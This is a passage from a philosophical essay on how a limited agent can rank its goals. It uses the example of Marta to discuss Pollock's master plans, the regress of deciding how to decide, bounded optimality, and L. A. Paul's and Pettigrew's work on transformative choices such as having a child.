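Pollock went on to argue that there is rarely a best plan in a complicated world, because a planner can nearly always improve a plan by adding to it. In his example from *Against Optimality*, an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Going to the first office is therefore better than going to the second. But going to the second and then recharging the battery may be better than only going to the first. That plan is worse than going to the first office and then recharging, which may be worse than a still longer plan. Unless the agent can limit the options in some principled way, there is a better alternative to every plan.

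A plan that covered every situation for the rest of an agent's existence would leave nothing to add, but no real agent could construct one. Pollock calculates that an agent able to notice just 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to provide for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. People can find the best plan for a small, closed problem, though life seldom presents such a short list of possible actions. Pollock imagines 300 blocks on a table, half of them likely to be greasy, and a button for each that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Removing a block earns $100, and each push costs $2. The arm always removes a clean block but succeeds with a greasy one only a tenth of the time. With 300 chances to push, people quickly see that the best plan is to push each button once.

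Pollock's alternative is for the agent to keep one overall plan and try to improve it. This "master plan" combines all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. If M is the master plan, C is a possible change to it, and EV is expected value, the agent makes the change when

EV(M with C) − EV(M) > 0.

Suppose Marta plans to take up running, worth 34 points, and Portuguese, worth 27, for a total of 61 if neither affects the other. She has ten hours left, exactly enough for the novel, which is worth 10 points by itself. But the novel and Portuguese interfere with each other, and she estimated earlier that they are worth only 16 points together. Adding the novel would therefore lower the value of her plan by 11 points, to 34 + 16 = 50.

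Some improvements require several changes at once. In another of Pollock's examples, an agent plans to carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck in a single trip, which may damage the springs. Two trips would be better if the agent has time, but switching means dropping one plan and adding two. Pollock allows such combined changes, so his agent can escape from a poor plan that, like Ruth's laboratory plan, no single change would improve. The agent still has to think of the right combination. Pollock expects this to be manageable because he assumes that the values of separate plans ordinarily add up and that an agent can notice the exceptions. Marta has more exceptions to look out for than this suggests, because all her goals compete for the same evenings.

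This method differs from satisficing. Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan better than doing nothing and replaces it when a better one turns up. A satisficer would reject a plan that fell below her aspiration level, and would be content with one that reached it even after discovering something better. In his summary of *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock recommends finding good master plans and improving them "as better ones come along". Marta could therefore start running in September without first deciding that running was good enough for the next ten years.

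But the wine example is a problem for Pollock's rule. Suppose the immortal owner plans to drink the wine on New Year's Eve. Waiting until 1 January would improve his plan, so by the rule he should wait, and the same reasoning would apply the next day. If he considers every such improvement, he will never drink the wine. Pollock's agent therefore also needs something like Schmidtz's deadline, after which it stops looking for improvements and acts.

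The rule also requires the agent to put values on outcomes before comparing plans. *Thinking about Acting* argues that these values can't be based on preferences, because no real agent could do the computation. It proposes an alternative that Pollock compares to the views of Jeremy Bentham, who measured value by pleasure and pain. If that alternative is right, Marta has a standard for judging her final goals. But she could reject it and still accept Pollock's advice on improving plans, since the formula would work just as well with values from another source.

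### Subgoals for a short-sighted planner

A limited agent may also pursue a large goal badly because it can't plan far enough ahead, and a well-chosen smaller goal can help. In *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023) tried to calculate which smaller goal would help most.

Singhi and colleagues used a simulated farm on an alien planet. Over 20 rounds, the player adjusts costly resources to bring five quantities close to their targets and keep them there. One quantity, Crowding, grows exponentially unless the player controls it. The simulated players looked only one round ahead and always moved in the direction that seemed to bring them closest to the final goal immediately. The researchers based the size of these moves on how people behaved in an earlier study.

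The researchers then searched for the subgoal that would most improve these players' scores. For every pair of the five quantities, they tested ten rounds of 1,000 candidate subgoals, using the best fifth of each round to generate the next. The best subgoal was to bring Crowding to within 2 of 0 and a quantity called SpaceWorms to within 6 of 4 before pursuing all five targets. Simulated players given this subgoal scored 0.696 on average, compared with 0.069 for those without it. The subgoal helped by directing players to the danger they could not foresee.

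The results for people were much weaker. In the main experiment, 150 people received the subgoal first and 152 went straight to the final goal. Average scores were 1.33 with the subgoal and 1.23 without it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.11). Significantly more people earned a positive score with the subgoal (43.3 per cent against 31.6 per cent), and the subgoal group also used fewer resources. Singhi and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, though broadly consistent with a small benefit. Once Crowding passed a certain point, players could no longer control the farm, and scores varied so much that a real effect would have been hard to detect. The experiment also covered only one farm and did not compare the calculated subgoal with ones that people might have chosen for themselves.

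The calculation is far too demanding for the planner it is meant to help. Five quantities make ten pairs, so the search involved 100,000 candidate subgoals, each tested on 30 simulated players. Someone who can plan only one step ahead would have to get such a subgoal from someone else, such as a manager or teacher.

According to Singhi and colleagues, earlier work by Correa and colleagues (2020 and 2022) defines the best series of subgoals as the one that minimises the combined effort of choosing actions and carrying them out. If a task takes six steps, with three options at each, planning it all at once means considering 3⁶ = 729 routes. With a subgoal after the third step, the agent can plan each half separately and consider only 27 + 27 = 54. The subgoal may rule out the shortest route, but if the detour is small, the reduction in planning outweighs the extra walking. Correa and colleagues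 assumed that the agent always reaches its goal in the end, but most players on the alien farm did not reach theirs.

All these studies rank subgoals under a fixed final goal. Singhi and colleagues set the five targets themselves and judged every subgoal by how much it helped players reach them. With different targets, another subgoal might have ranked first, but the calculation could not have shown which targets were worth having. Once Marta has chosen the novel, she could use the same approach to decide whether to write an outline or a first chapter, but not to compare the novel with the cello if she wants each only for its own sake.

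## The regress of deciding how to decide

Marta could choose among her goals by satisficing, estimating expected values, or improving a provisional plan. She has to pick one of these methods before she can rank anything, and she may want a method for making that choice too.

Thorstad builds the series with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the simplest description of her problem, D₀, the options are amounts of money. But she could think before choosing, so a fuller description, D₁, adds ways of deciding on an amount. She could also think about which of those ways to use, so D₂ adds ways of choosing among them, and so on. Each description improves on the last by including options it left out, so a theorist who accepts D₁ has no obvious ground for rejecting D₂. In Marta's case, D₀ contains her goals, D₁ adds taking trial lessons and spending an evening listing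 pros and cons, and D₂ adds asking a friend which of these works better.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, credits Gilbert Ryle with reviving the old worry about regress in 1949, as the claim that any rational criterion for deciding leads to an endless series of decisions.

The regress would be a problem even if it took a finite amount of time. Suppose Marta needs an hour to compare her goals, 12 minutes to choose a way of comparing them, and a fifth of the previous level's time at each further level. Infinitely many levels would take 60 / (1 − 0.2) = 75 minutes in total. But she has to settle each level before she starts on the one below it, so if there is no highest level, she cannot begin.

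In daily life people do stop, usually after a level or two. For Lin (2014), the problem is to explain why stopping there is rational. Part of the answer may be that deliberating at higher levels helps little. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, observes that higher levels provide less and less information that isn't available lower down, and that most artificial reasoning systems rely on well-chosen defaults at the first or second level. He adds that an agent who stops at one level has in effect decided for all the levels above it. If Marta simply makes a list, she has also decided not to ask her friend about lists, and not to wonder whether her friend is a good judge of them.

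### The whole tower as one problem

Economists often explain imperfect choices by supposing that agents use the best decision procedure their limits allow. This looks inconsistent, because an agent that can't find the best action is assumed to have found the best procedure, which may be harder to find. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to show that the assumption is legitimate.

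Lipman starts from the fact that someone can know something without knowing what follows from it. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so only one answer is logically possible, but he lets the agent treat both as possible until it has worked out the answer. If the agent thinks them equally likely and cares only about its average winnings, either choice is worth $100. If it knew the answer, it would take the bet when the number was not prime and the $100 when it was, for an average of $150. Working out the answer is therefore worth up to $50.

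The agent may not know whether its calculator can handle such a number, or how long the calculation would take. This new uncertainty is about a procedure, and the agent may have ways to reduce it, such as buying a book of algorithms, but it may be unsure about the book too.

Lipman wants a description of the problem that leaves nothing out. Let O be a set of options, U(O) the agent's uncertainty about them, and D(U(O)) everything the agent could do, including every way of reducing that uncertainty. The description is complete if

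O = D(U(O)),

because then every way of thinking further is already among the options, and the agent's uncertainty about all of them is already in the model.

Collecting all the finite levels does not generally produce a set that generates no new options. A procedure could start with a computation from the lowest level, then use one that first becomes available at the next level, and continue up the levels without end. No finite level contains this procedure, so the collection of finite levels doesn't either. Lipman therefore continues the construction past all the finite levels, as set theorists do when they count beyond infinity, and proves that it eventually reaches a set that generates no new options. The finite levels are enough under stricter conditions, including a limit on the number of steps in a procedure and only finitely many possible results for each computation.

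Lipman argues that at that point the theorist can assume the agent takes whichever option it perceives as best. The agent's perceptions may be badly mistaken, but he asks why anyone would see one option as best and take another.

This answers the charge that the economist is inconsistent, but it helps Marta much less. The theorist, not the agent, carries out the construction, and the proof shows that a complete description exists without showing how to write it down. Lipman also points out that no procedure in the final set can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself. So even in the complete model, Marta would choose a procedure while still somewhat unsure of it, based on how good it seemed to her before she had thought about it.

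Mongin and Walliser had studied infinite sequences of decisions in 1988, with an approach and conclusions that Lipman describes as quite different from his. Mongin later adapted their framework to a simple model of a firm. He argues that optimising is irrational in some circumstances, because the effort can be out of proportion to what it achieves. This goes further than many followers of Simon, who accept that a rational agent need not optimise but still count optimising as one way of being rational. Mongin admits that his conclusions are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Thorstad also reports that a solution exists in Mongin's model only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the world is like. If Marta met this condition, she would choose the novel whether or not she could write.

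### Stopping because it is good enough

In 1983, Jon Elster proposed a simpler way to end the regress. As Thorstad describes it, the agent should decide at some level to stop deliberating and act. Elster thought the agent would do this by satisficing, and that doing so would be fully rational.

Thorstad agrees that agents should often act without further thought, but says that a solution to the regress has to argue for this. Nothing guarantees that someone who stops thinking will do satisfactorily well. Satisficing also requires an aspiration level, an order in which to look at the options and a way to adjust the level, and people often deliberate about all of these. If Marta asks how to set her aspiration level, she is back in the regress she was trying to escape.

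Elster's defenders could reply that the agent needn't choose her threshold. Perhaps she has always wanted something that gets her out of the house twice a week. Then she can satisfice without first deciding what would be good enough. This seems a fair account of how people actually escape the regress, but it does not show that they are right to use the thresholds they happen to have. Someone with low expectations could stop searching far too soon.

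### Judging each level separately

Thorstad rejects two common views of how an agent's thinking relates to its actions. The first, which he finds in Simon, treats an action as rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Applied to the regress, this view makes Marta's choice of goal rational if that choice follows from the best option in Lipman's completed set. The second, which Slote held, lowers the standard and counts an action as rational if it is good enough.

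Suppose Marta's better goal is worth 10 points more to her than the alternative. A quick look through her notes would identify the better goal 70 per cent of the time and take almost no time or effort. A careful evening with them would identify it 90 per cent of the time but take time and effort worth 4 points. The quick look has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points and the careful evening 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so she should take the quick look. Now suppose her notes clearly favour the novel, but she skims them and chooses the cello. Her choice was rational if good deliberation makes a choice rational, but if a choice must instead be good enough, it was rational only if the cello met that standard. On Thorstad's view, she deliberated rationally but chose irrationally.

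He supports this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. They seem to sense that they may be wrong, since they take longer and feel less confident than on similar questions without a tempting wrong answer. It may still be sensible for them to trust the quick answer, because checking every quick answer would waste a lot of effort, even though not checking leads to occasional mistakes. So their control over their thinking may be rational even though the thinking and the answer are not. When people see the correct answer, they withdraw their own instead of defending it as good enough.

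Another of his examples is less persuasive. A mother with too many urgent problems gives them all her attention and divides it as well as anyone could, but she takes out a loan she can't repay and loses the family's home. Thorstad thinks her family can blame her for the loan, and infers that she acted irrationally. Plenty of people would say that nobody should blame her, because she couldn't have divided her attention any better.

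His own view, which he calls level separation, applies the same maximising standard at each level. An action is rational if no alternative action has a higher expected utility, and a method is rational if no alternative method does, after accounting for the time and effort of using it. An agent therefore faces several well-defined problems, which it needn't solve together, and only at levels where it has real options. For people, that probably means the first few levels. Even if Marta could deliberate at the twelfth level, she would almost certainly be rational to do nothing there. She also doesn't need a theory of her own thinking to manage the lower levels, since people seem to control much of their deliberation through feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right.

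On this view, the answer to Lin's question is that stopping is rational when going on would not be worth the time and effort, whether or not the agent has checked that. This will frustrate anyone who wants assurance that she was right to stop, but requiring such assurance at every level would restart the regress. A drawback is that the view gives Marta a test for her method but no way to find out whether it passes. The test is also severe, because a limited agent will rarely find the best method. Thorstad allows that rationality may come in degrees, which makes this less of a problem.

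Goals pose a more basic difficulty. Thorstad can judge the method apart from the action because the same utilities are available at both levels. In the example, a point lost to an evening's thought counts as much as a point gained from a better goal. If Marta doesn't yet know what matters most to her, she has no such points, and the value of an evening depends on the question she would spend it trying to answer.

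### The best program for a limited machine

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary or "type I" rationality from type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Doyle illustrates the difference with an agent that can either calculate the right choice or toss a coin. The agent should calculate if it has unlimited time, but it should toss the coin if the calculation would finish after the deadline and a late answer is as bad as a wrong one.

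Type II rationality runs straight into the regress. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, read Good as asking for the best possible sequence of computations for each decision. But finding that sequence also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem. They propose looking for the best program instead. Let M be a machine and L the set of all programs it can run, and let **E** be a set of environments in which each environment E has probability p(E). The value of a program l is

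V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · U(what happens when M runs l in E),

where U scores whole histories of the world. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L,

which means the program in L with the highest value.

U scores what happens, including while the machine is still calculating, so the program's slowness automatically counts against it. A chess program that searched for the perfect move every time would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. At least one of these programs must have the best expected results under tournament conditions. Nobody knows which, but the machine can run it, so the machine can meet the standard.

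In simple settings they can say exactly what the best program is. Suppose an agent has several decision procedures, each with an expected quality q and a running time t. If there is a fixed deadline, the agent should run the procedure with the highest q that finishes in time. If time has a constant cost c, it should run the one with the highest q − c·t. Marta might estimate these figures for three ways of choosing a goal:

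| Method | Quality (q) | Hours (t) | q − c·t when c = 0.5 | q − c·t when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening's hunch | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| A weekend of trial lessons | 9 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| A month of trials | 10 | 20 | 0 | −10 |

If her only constraint is a ten-hour deadline, she should spend the weekend on trial lessons. She should do the same if she loses half a point for each hour she spends, but if she loses a whole point, she should go with the hunch.

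Bounded optimality avoids the regress inside the agent by having a designer do the optimising, so the agent just runs its program. But the designer is limited too and has to decide how long to search for good programs, which starts the regress again. This matters less when one search serves many decisions. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters by postcode, and a month spent improving it helps with every letter afterwards. Marta will choose her main goals only a few times in her life, so she can't spread the effort of a search over as many decisions.

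The designer also has to know what counts as success. Russell and Subramanian describe U as external to the agent and as defining the designer's problem. Doyle points out that a designer may care about how long a system lasts and how well it sells, while its users may care about its patience and convenience. The system's own preferences may differ from both, especially if it revises them with experience. The definition of bounded optimality does not specify which of these measures to use. If Marta acts as her own designer, the best program for her will probably put writing first if she scores her life by finished books, and the cello first if she scores it by evenings of music. The program ranks her goals well only relative to the U she has chosen, and choosing U already settles most of the ranking of her final goals.

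Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster's thin theory of rationality takes preferences as given, while his broad theory also covers whether beliefs and preferences are rational. Bounded optimality is an unusually careful theory, but it is still thin in Elster's sense because it takes preferences as given.

### What an hour of thought costs

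Every approach so far assumes that an agent can measure what it gives up by spending time thinking. Marta can do this when she is choosing a cello teacher. An hour spent comparing teachers is an hour she can't practice, and she measures both by how well she will play. But when she is choosing between final goals, the value of the hour she gives up depends on which goal she uses to measure it.

Suppose she is deciding between coaching and the novel, and has a free hour on Saturday morning. Spending the hour on more thought would improve her decision by 3 units. She would lose 1 unit by the standards of coaching, because the children don't train until the afternoon, but 5 by the standards of the novel, because she writes best in the morning.

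- Coaching: 3 − 1 = 2, so she should think.
- The novel: 3 − 5 = −2, so she should get on with writing.

She can't settle the matter by averaging. If w is the weight she gives to coaching and 1 − w the weight she gives to the novel, the hour of thinking is worth 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2. She should think if w is above one half and not if it is below. But she was going to use that hour to work out how much weight coaching deserves. The example even makes her problem easier, since it assumes that units of the two goals are comparable and that a better decision is worth the same under both.

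This difficulty is a circle in Marta's reasoning at the first level, whereas the regress leads to ever higher levels. Moving to a higher level doesn't help, because she also has to put a value on an hour spent choosing a method. Separating the levels doesn't help either, since the goals have to supply the utilities for both.

The most natural way out is to use the goals she has now. If she currently gives coaching a weight of 0.6, the hour is worth 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4 units, so she should think. She can do this immediately, and it treats her present weights only as a starting point. But the method discourages people from questioning demanding goals. The Count of Monte Cristo, judging by his present goals, would find that every hour of reflection took too much time from his revenge, and so would never ask whether revenge was worth his life. The method also can't help someone like Kate as a teenager,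 who had no goals definite enough to judge what an hour of reflection was worth.

In his account of halting, Doyle suggests that an agent may judge a decision to stop by the expectations and preferences it has as a result of stopping. After a month of writing, Marta could ask herself whether she still thinks she was right not to spend that Saturday on the question. The Count would pass this test too, which limits how much she should trust it.

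Marta could instead value an hour by what all her candidate goals have in common. Each of them needs her to be healthy, rested and solvent, so she shouldn't give up a night's sleep to make the decision, whichever goal comes first. This works for losses that would be serious under every goal, but it doesn't settle what an ordinary hour is worth. Coaching and the novel both need her time, but the same hour has a different value for each. A neutral rule for combining these values would help, but Doyle reports a result, modelled on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that suggests there is no general and uncontroversial way to merge several measures of value into one.

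She can sometimes avoid the disagreement by doing her thinking at a different time. She can't write or coach on the bus home from work, so she might lose only 1 unit by either standard if she thinks there, and doing so would be worthwhile under both goals.

An outside standard would determine how much she gives up by spending an hour on thought, if there is such a standard and she can apply it. If Bentham was right, for example, she gives up whatever pleasure she would otherwise have had in that hour. But philosophers disagree about which standard is correct, and she would need time to study their arguments. Relying on a standard here is also somewhat self-defeating, because someone who knew that an hour of writing was really worth 5 and an hour of coaching only 1 would already know much of what she was trying to find out. Rougher knowledge might be enough. Two years of writing at ten hours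 a week would take about 1,000 hours, so an hour of thought beforehand is little to give up by almost any standard.

That suggests the problem has limited effect. Each further hour of thinking usually helps less than the one before. Suppose successive hours would improve Marta's decision by 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 units, and each hour again loses her 1 unit measured by coaching and 5 measured by the novel. The first four hours are then worthwhile measured by coaching, but only the first two measured by the novel. On either measure she should think for at least two hours and at most four, so only the third and fourth hours are in dispute. Levi's rule would let her stop after two, three or four hours, since each of these is best for some weight between 0 and 1. She can pick one without having settled how to measure the loss.

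The gap won't always be so narrow. If an hour of thinking lost her 20 units by the novel's measure, because a publisher's deadline was that afternoon, then by that measure she shouldn't think at all. The method works best for decisions she can take up before any of the candidates becomes urgent.

### Limited agents without an ideal

Much of the regress comes from comparing a limited agent with one that has optimised everything, including its own thinking. Millgram (2019) argues in *Bounded Agency* that this is the wrong comparison. He distinguishes two kinds of work on bounded rationality. In the older kind, theorists know the correct procedure in principle, and a shortcut is a substitute that takes less effort. Newer work drops the assumption that there always is a correct procedure. Almost nobody's preferences meet the conditions for having a utility function, so for most people the instruction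 to maximise expected utility has no definite meaning and gives no correct answer against which to judge a shortcut.

He extends the point from rationality to agency, focusing on agents' ability to stay on course. A ball kicked across a car park may stop if the wind blows or a child picks it up, but a person walking to her car will go round obstacles. Agents also have to withstand reasons for changing course, such as a colleague's request to cover a class on a day set aside for gardening. What keeps an agent on course depends on its environment. An agent driven only by desires may be lost when those desires no longer apply, like a social climber after a revolution has abolished the aristocracy. An agent that does more of whatever is going well can find new goals in such a situation, but is vulnerable to addiction. One that relies on plans does badly where nothing is predictable.

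An ideal agent would have to stay on course everywhere, so its motives would have to keep changing. Millgram compares it to the hero of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in wherever he goes. Someone might try to fit into a hostile society out of fear, and into a newly founded kibbutz out of enthusiasm for its ideals. If one person moved between them and his motives changed completely, it is hard to say what would make fitting in a single project that he had stuck to. Millgram concludes that we have no coherent idea of an agent that stays on course through every such change. He recommends studying the kinds of limited agent that exist, one at a time, as botanists once studied plants.

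The argument works against an ideal for all environments, but it does not rule out more modest ideals. Russell and Subramanian, for example, define the best program only for a given machine, set of environments and measure of success. Millgram could reply that people seldom have a definite measure of success. This seems right about Marta, and it counts against Thorstad too, because a maximising standard does not clearly apply where her preferences have gaps.

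Millgram still needs a standard. He says that shortcuts should give good enough answers in time, and whether an answer is good enough depends on what the agent is trying to do. Staying on course can't be the standard, because the Count of Monte Cristo would easily meet it. Under Millgram's approach, Marta doesn't have to find the perfect amount of thought, but she still doesn't know which goal should determine how much an hour of her time is worth.

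It does change her question about method to what kind of agent she is and what her next year will be like. If her working hours are regular, she can plan her 20 free hours in September and expect to keep to the plan. If her employer changes her shifts every week, she may do better to try things and continue with whatever is going well, allowing extra time for activities like the cello, where early progress is slow.

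## Goals that change the person who adopts them

Marta has judged her goals by scores, by aspiration levels and by how well they fit her other ends. All of these could change if she took up a sixth goal she has begun to consider, having a child. A child would fill her 20 free hours and probably change how much she values an hour. She might then disagree with the ranking she made in September but still have to live with its results.

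The philosopher L. A. Paul drew wide attention to this problem with *Transformative Experience* (2014). In the opening chapter, "Becoming a Vampire", she imagines that one painless bite would permanently turn you into a vampire. Your friends have all accepted the offer. They say they love their new lives but can't explain them to a human. You don't know what their lives are like, so you can't compare them with yours. The friends who recommend the change also now have the preferences of vampires.

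Paul thinks that people choosing whether to have a first child are in much the same position. The argument of Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally by expected utility, an agent needs at least an approximate value for each outcome that matters.
2. People usually choose whether to have a child largely by what they think it would be like for them.
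3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
4. If she doesn't know what it is like, she can't give it even an approximate value.
5. So nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or to remain childless, on the basis of what she thinks it would be like.

To support the third premise, Paul borrows a thought experiment from Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you learn something from it in this way, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a child is usually both.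 So even if Marta could work out how much she would value a child by her present standards, she might value the child quite differently once she had one.

Marta could still choose rationally on other grounds, as farmers once did when they had children because they needed more workers. In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes Paul's statement that the lesson is not that people can never make this decision rationally. The argument also applies to people who stay childless because they are sure they would hate being parents.

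Marta is unsure how good or bad parenthood would be for her, as well as how likely each outcome is. When she considered the novel, she scored publication at 100 and had to guess her chance of achieving it. Decision theorists have rules for people who can't even guess the odds, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but these rules still require values for the outcomes. Marta could list "parenthood is delightful" and "parenthood is dreadful" as possibilities, but Paul would reply that she doesn't know how delightful or how dreadful. This seems a little strict, since Marta has been exhausted, frightened and in love, and may be able to set some limits on those values. How narrow she can make the limits depends on what she can learn from other people.

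### Learning from parents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes several arguments that people can know something about parenthood in advance. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that parents predictably lose sleep and money, and that many childless people already know how that feels. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good enough imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood.

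Paul replies to Harman that if someone's earlier experience was similar enough to having a child, it had already transformed her, and having a child would not. This reply preserves the claim that nobody can know in advance what a transformative experience will be like, but it leaves unclear who faces one. Marta would have to find out whether her own experience is similar enough, which may be hard to judge without having had a child.

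Another objection is to the fourth premise. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. They argue that you can rationally look because you know the experience is good, even if you don't know what it is like. Paul answers that you would not be basing your choice on what the experience is like, and that in a choice this personal you should assign the value yourself rather than take it from other people.

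The box seems to refute the fourth premise as it stands. Paul also concedes that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and told you what values to assign, you could use decision theory, although she doubts that the duplicate could convey what the experience was like. Marta has no duplicate, but parents who resemble her can give her weaker evidence of the same kind. This leaves Paul's argument with only a doubt about how good that evidence is and a claim that people want to make this choice without relying on it.

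The evidence on whether having children makes people better off is not very good. Paul calls parents lucky if they are better off than they would have been without children, and unlucky if they are worse off. Childless people are likewise lucky or unlucky compared with how they would have fared as parents. If most parents were lucky and most childless people unlucky, Marta would have a reason to have a child. The studies Paul cites, all from 2013 or earlier, do not show this. Many found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with life on average, and that people who had never had children were about as satisfied as parents whose children had left home. Another found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers.

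These averages don't show how many parents fall into each class. If 60 per cent of parents gained 5 points of wellbeing and 40 per cent lost 10, the average would fall by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 point, even though most parents gained. Researchers also can't observe the same person both with and without a child. They normally deal with this problem by assigning people to groups at random, but Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that even this may fail when the treatment radically changes the people who receive it, because the groups then no longer match and the data don't show the mismatch.

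Marta also doesn't know which statistics apply to her. In an example from Sarah Moss, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who hasn't decided about the epidural can't assume that her own chance is 50 per cent. Marta may belong to an exceptional group that researchers haven't identified, and a limited agent can't check every possible group.

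Paul would find it bizarre to rely on averages alone, even with better data. Her example is Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the averages. Sally could instead treat her longing as evidence and look for people who once felt the same. Paul says research on such individual predictions is at an early stage, and she suspects it will be of limited use.

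She suggests choosing by whether you want to discover who you would become. Marta could decide whether she wants that without predicting anything. But curiosity seems a poor reason for creating a person. It also doesn't help her choose between two transformative goals, such as having a child and emigrating, because she would discover something either way.

### Opting, converting and drifting

Before Paul's book appeared, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) argued in *Big Decisions* that decision theory does not suit every choice. She compared it to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. Small choices include picking a tin of soup, while large ones are irreversible decisions that change a person's core beliefs and desires.

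Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways people are transformed. A person opts when she knowingly makes a transformative decision, as Marta would if she signed adoption papers. A person converts when her outlook changes abruptly, often without anything she would call a decision. Ullmann-Margalit does not restrict conversion to religion, and quotes William James, who thought love, ambition or revenge could produce it. The Count of Monte Cristo, a contented sailor until enemies had him imprisoned, would be an example. A person drifts when the small choices of her ordinary life add up to a transformation she sees only when she looks back.

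Marta could drift into coaching. She covers for a friend one Saturday in September, agrees to help with a tournament in November, and by spring arranges her weeks around the team. She never ranks coaching above the novel. Each step makes sense given her preferences at the time, but the earlier steps have already changed those preferences. In September, she might have refused if someone had offered her the whole sequence at once.

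Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people can opt rationally, in the sense of choosing the best option, and recommended opting reasonably instead. Big decisions are dangerous because they are abrupt and irreversible, so a reasonable person makes them more gradual and easier to reverse, as when a couple lives together before marrying. But small steps can also lead people to drift. If Marta tries out family life by looking after her nephew every weekend, she should write down in advance what would make her stop, because each weekend may change the standard by which she judges the next.

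Ullmann-Margalit also describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child and became boring in just the way he had feared, but he was happy. He now approved of preferences he had not wanted to acquire. She asks how anyone could say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

His later happiness does not settle the question. Pettigrew discusses the same weakness in a common test for nudges (policies that steer people's choices), which is whether people approve of the result. If a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of the result only because her values changed. The earlier doubts about adaptive preferences apply here too.

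A person can also come to disapprove of her choice whichever way she decides. Pettigrew (2018), in the manuscript of *Choosing for Changing Selves* (published in 2019), describes Cheragh, who has had a great novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the finished book a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. Marta's novel could put her in the same position.

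### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew came to the subject after struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person should treat her past, present and future selves as members of a group and combine their utilities. For a possible course of events s in which she chooses option a, her combined utility is

U(a, s) = Σ αᵢ·Uᵢ(a, s),

where Uᵢ is the utility function of her self at time i, and the weights αᵢ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. She then takes the option whose combined utility has the highest expected value.

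On Pettigrew's view, the agent uses only her present probabilities, because all her selves want true beliefs and so none of them could complain if she used her best current estimate. But a self with different utilities could complain if she ignored those utilities.

Suppose Marta gives these scores to having a child and remaining childless:

| | Marta at 20 | Marta now | Marta in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
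| Child | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| No child | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The last column contains scores from two different people. The 12 is the score a mother would give to having her child, and the 6 is the score a childless woman would give to being childless. Each score counts only if Marta chooses the option that would make her that person.

If all three columns have equal weight, the child scores (2 + 4 + 12) / 3 = 6 and childlessness scores (8 + 7 + 6) / 3 = 7, so Marta should remain childless. If she ignores her past self and gives weight f to the future and 1 − f to the present, the child scores 4 + 8f and childlessness scores 7 − f. Having a child is then better whenever f is above one third. For example, if the present and future have equal weight, the child scores 8 and childlessness scores 6.5.

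The method can include uncertainty about how she will change. If Marta thinks there is a one in four chance that motherhood would leave her unmoved and she would score it at 0, the expected future score falls from 12 to 0.75 × 12 = 9. The child then scores 4 + 5f, which ranks first only if the future gets more than half the weight. She can estimate such probabilities from what happened to other people, but she again faces the problem of finding people like her.

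She doesn't always need the weights. If the child had scored higher in every column, it would have ranked first under any weighting. If she can only say that f is between 0.2 and 0.6, Levi's rule would let her keep both options.

### What could fix the weights

One simple proposal is to weight each self by how long it lasts. If Marta expects to live another 40 years, her future self would far outweigh her present one, and she should have the child. But this rule favours any goal she would come to love by adopting it. If training would leave her blissfully devoted to counting blades of grass, 40 years of high scores would count in favour of adopting that goal.

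She could avoid this by giving all the weight to her present self, but then a goal would rank no higher for teaching her to value it. She could compromise by giving more weight to selves that resemble her present one. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and to lose his ideals with age. He tells his wife to regard him as dead if he loses them, so he would presumably give that later self no weight. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) counts turning into someone you now find morally objectionable among the risks of choosing to transform, and it seems odd to count that person's satisfaction as a benefit.

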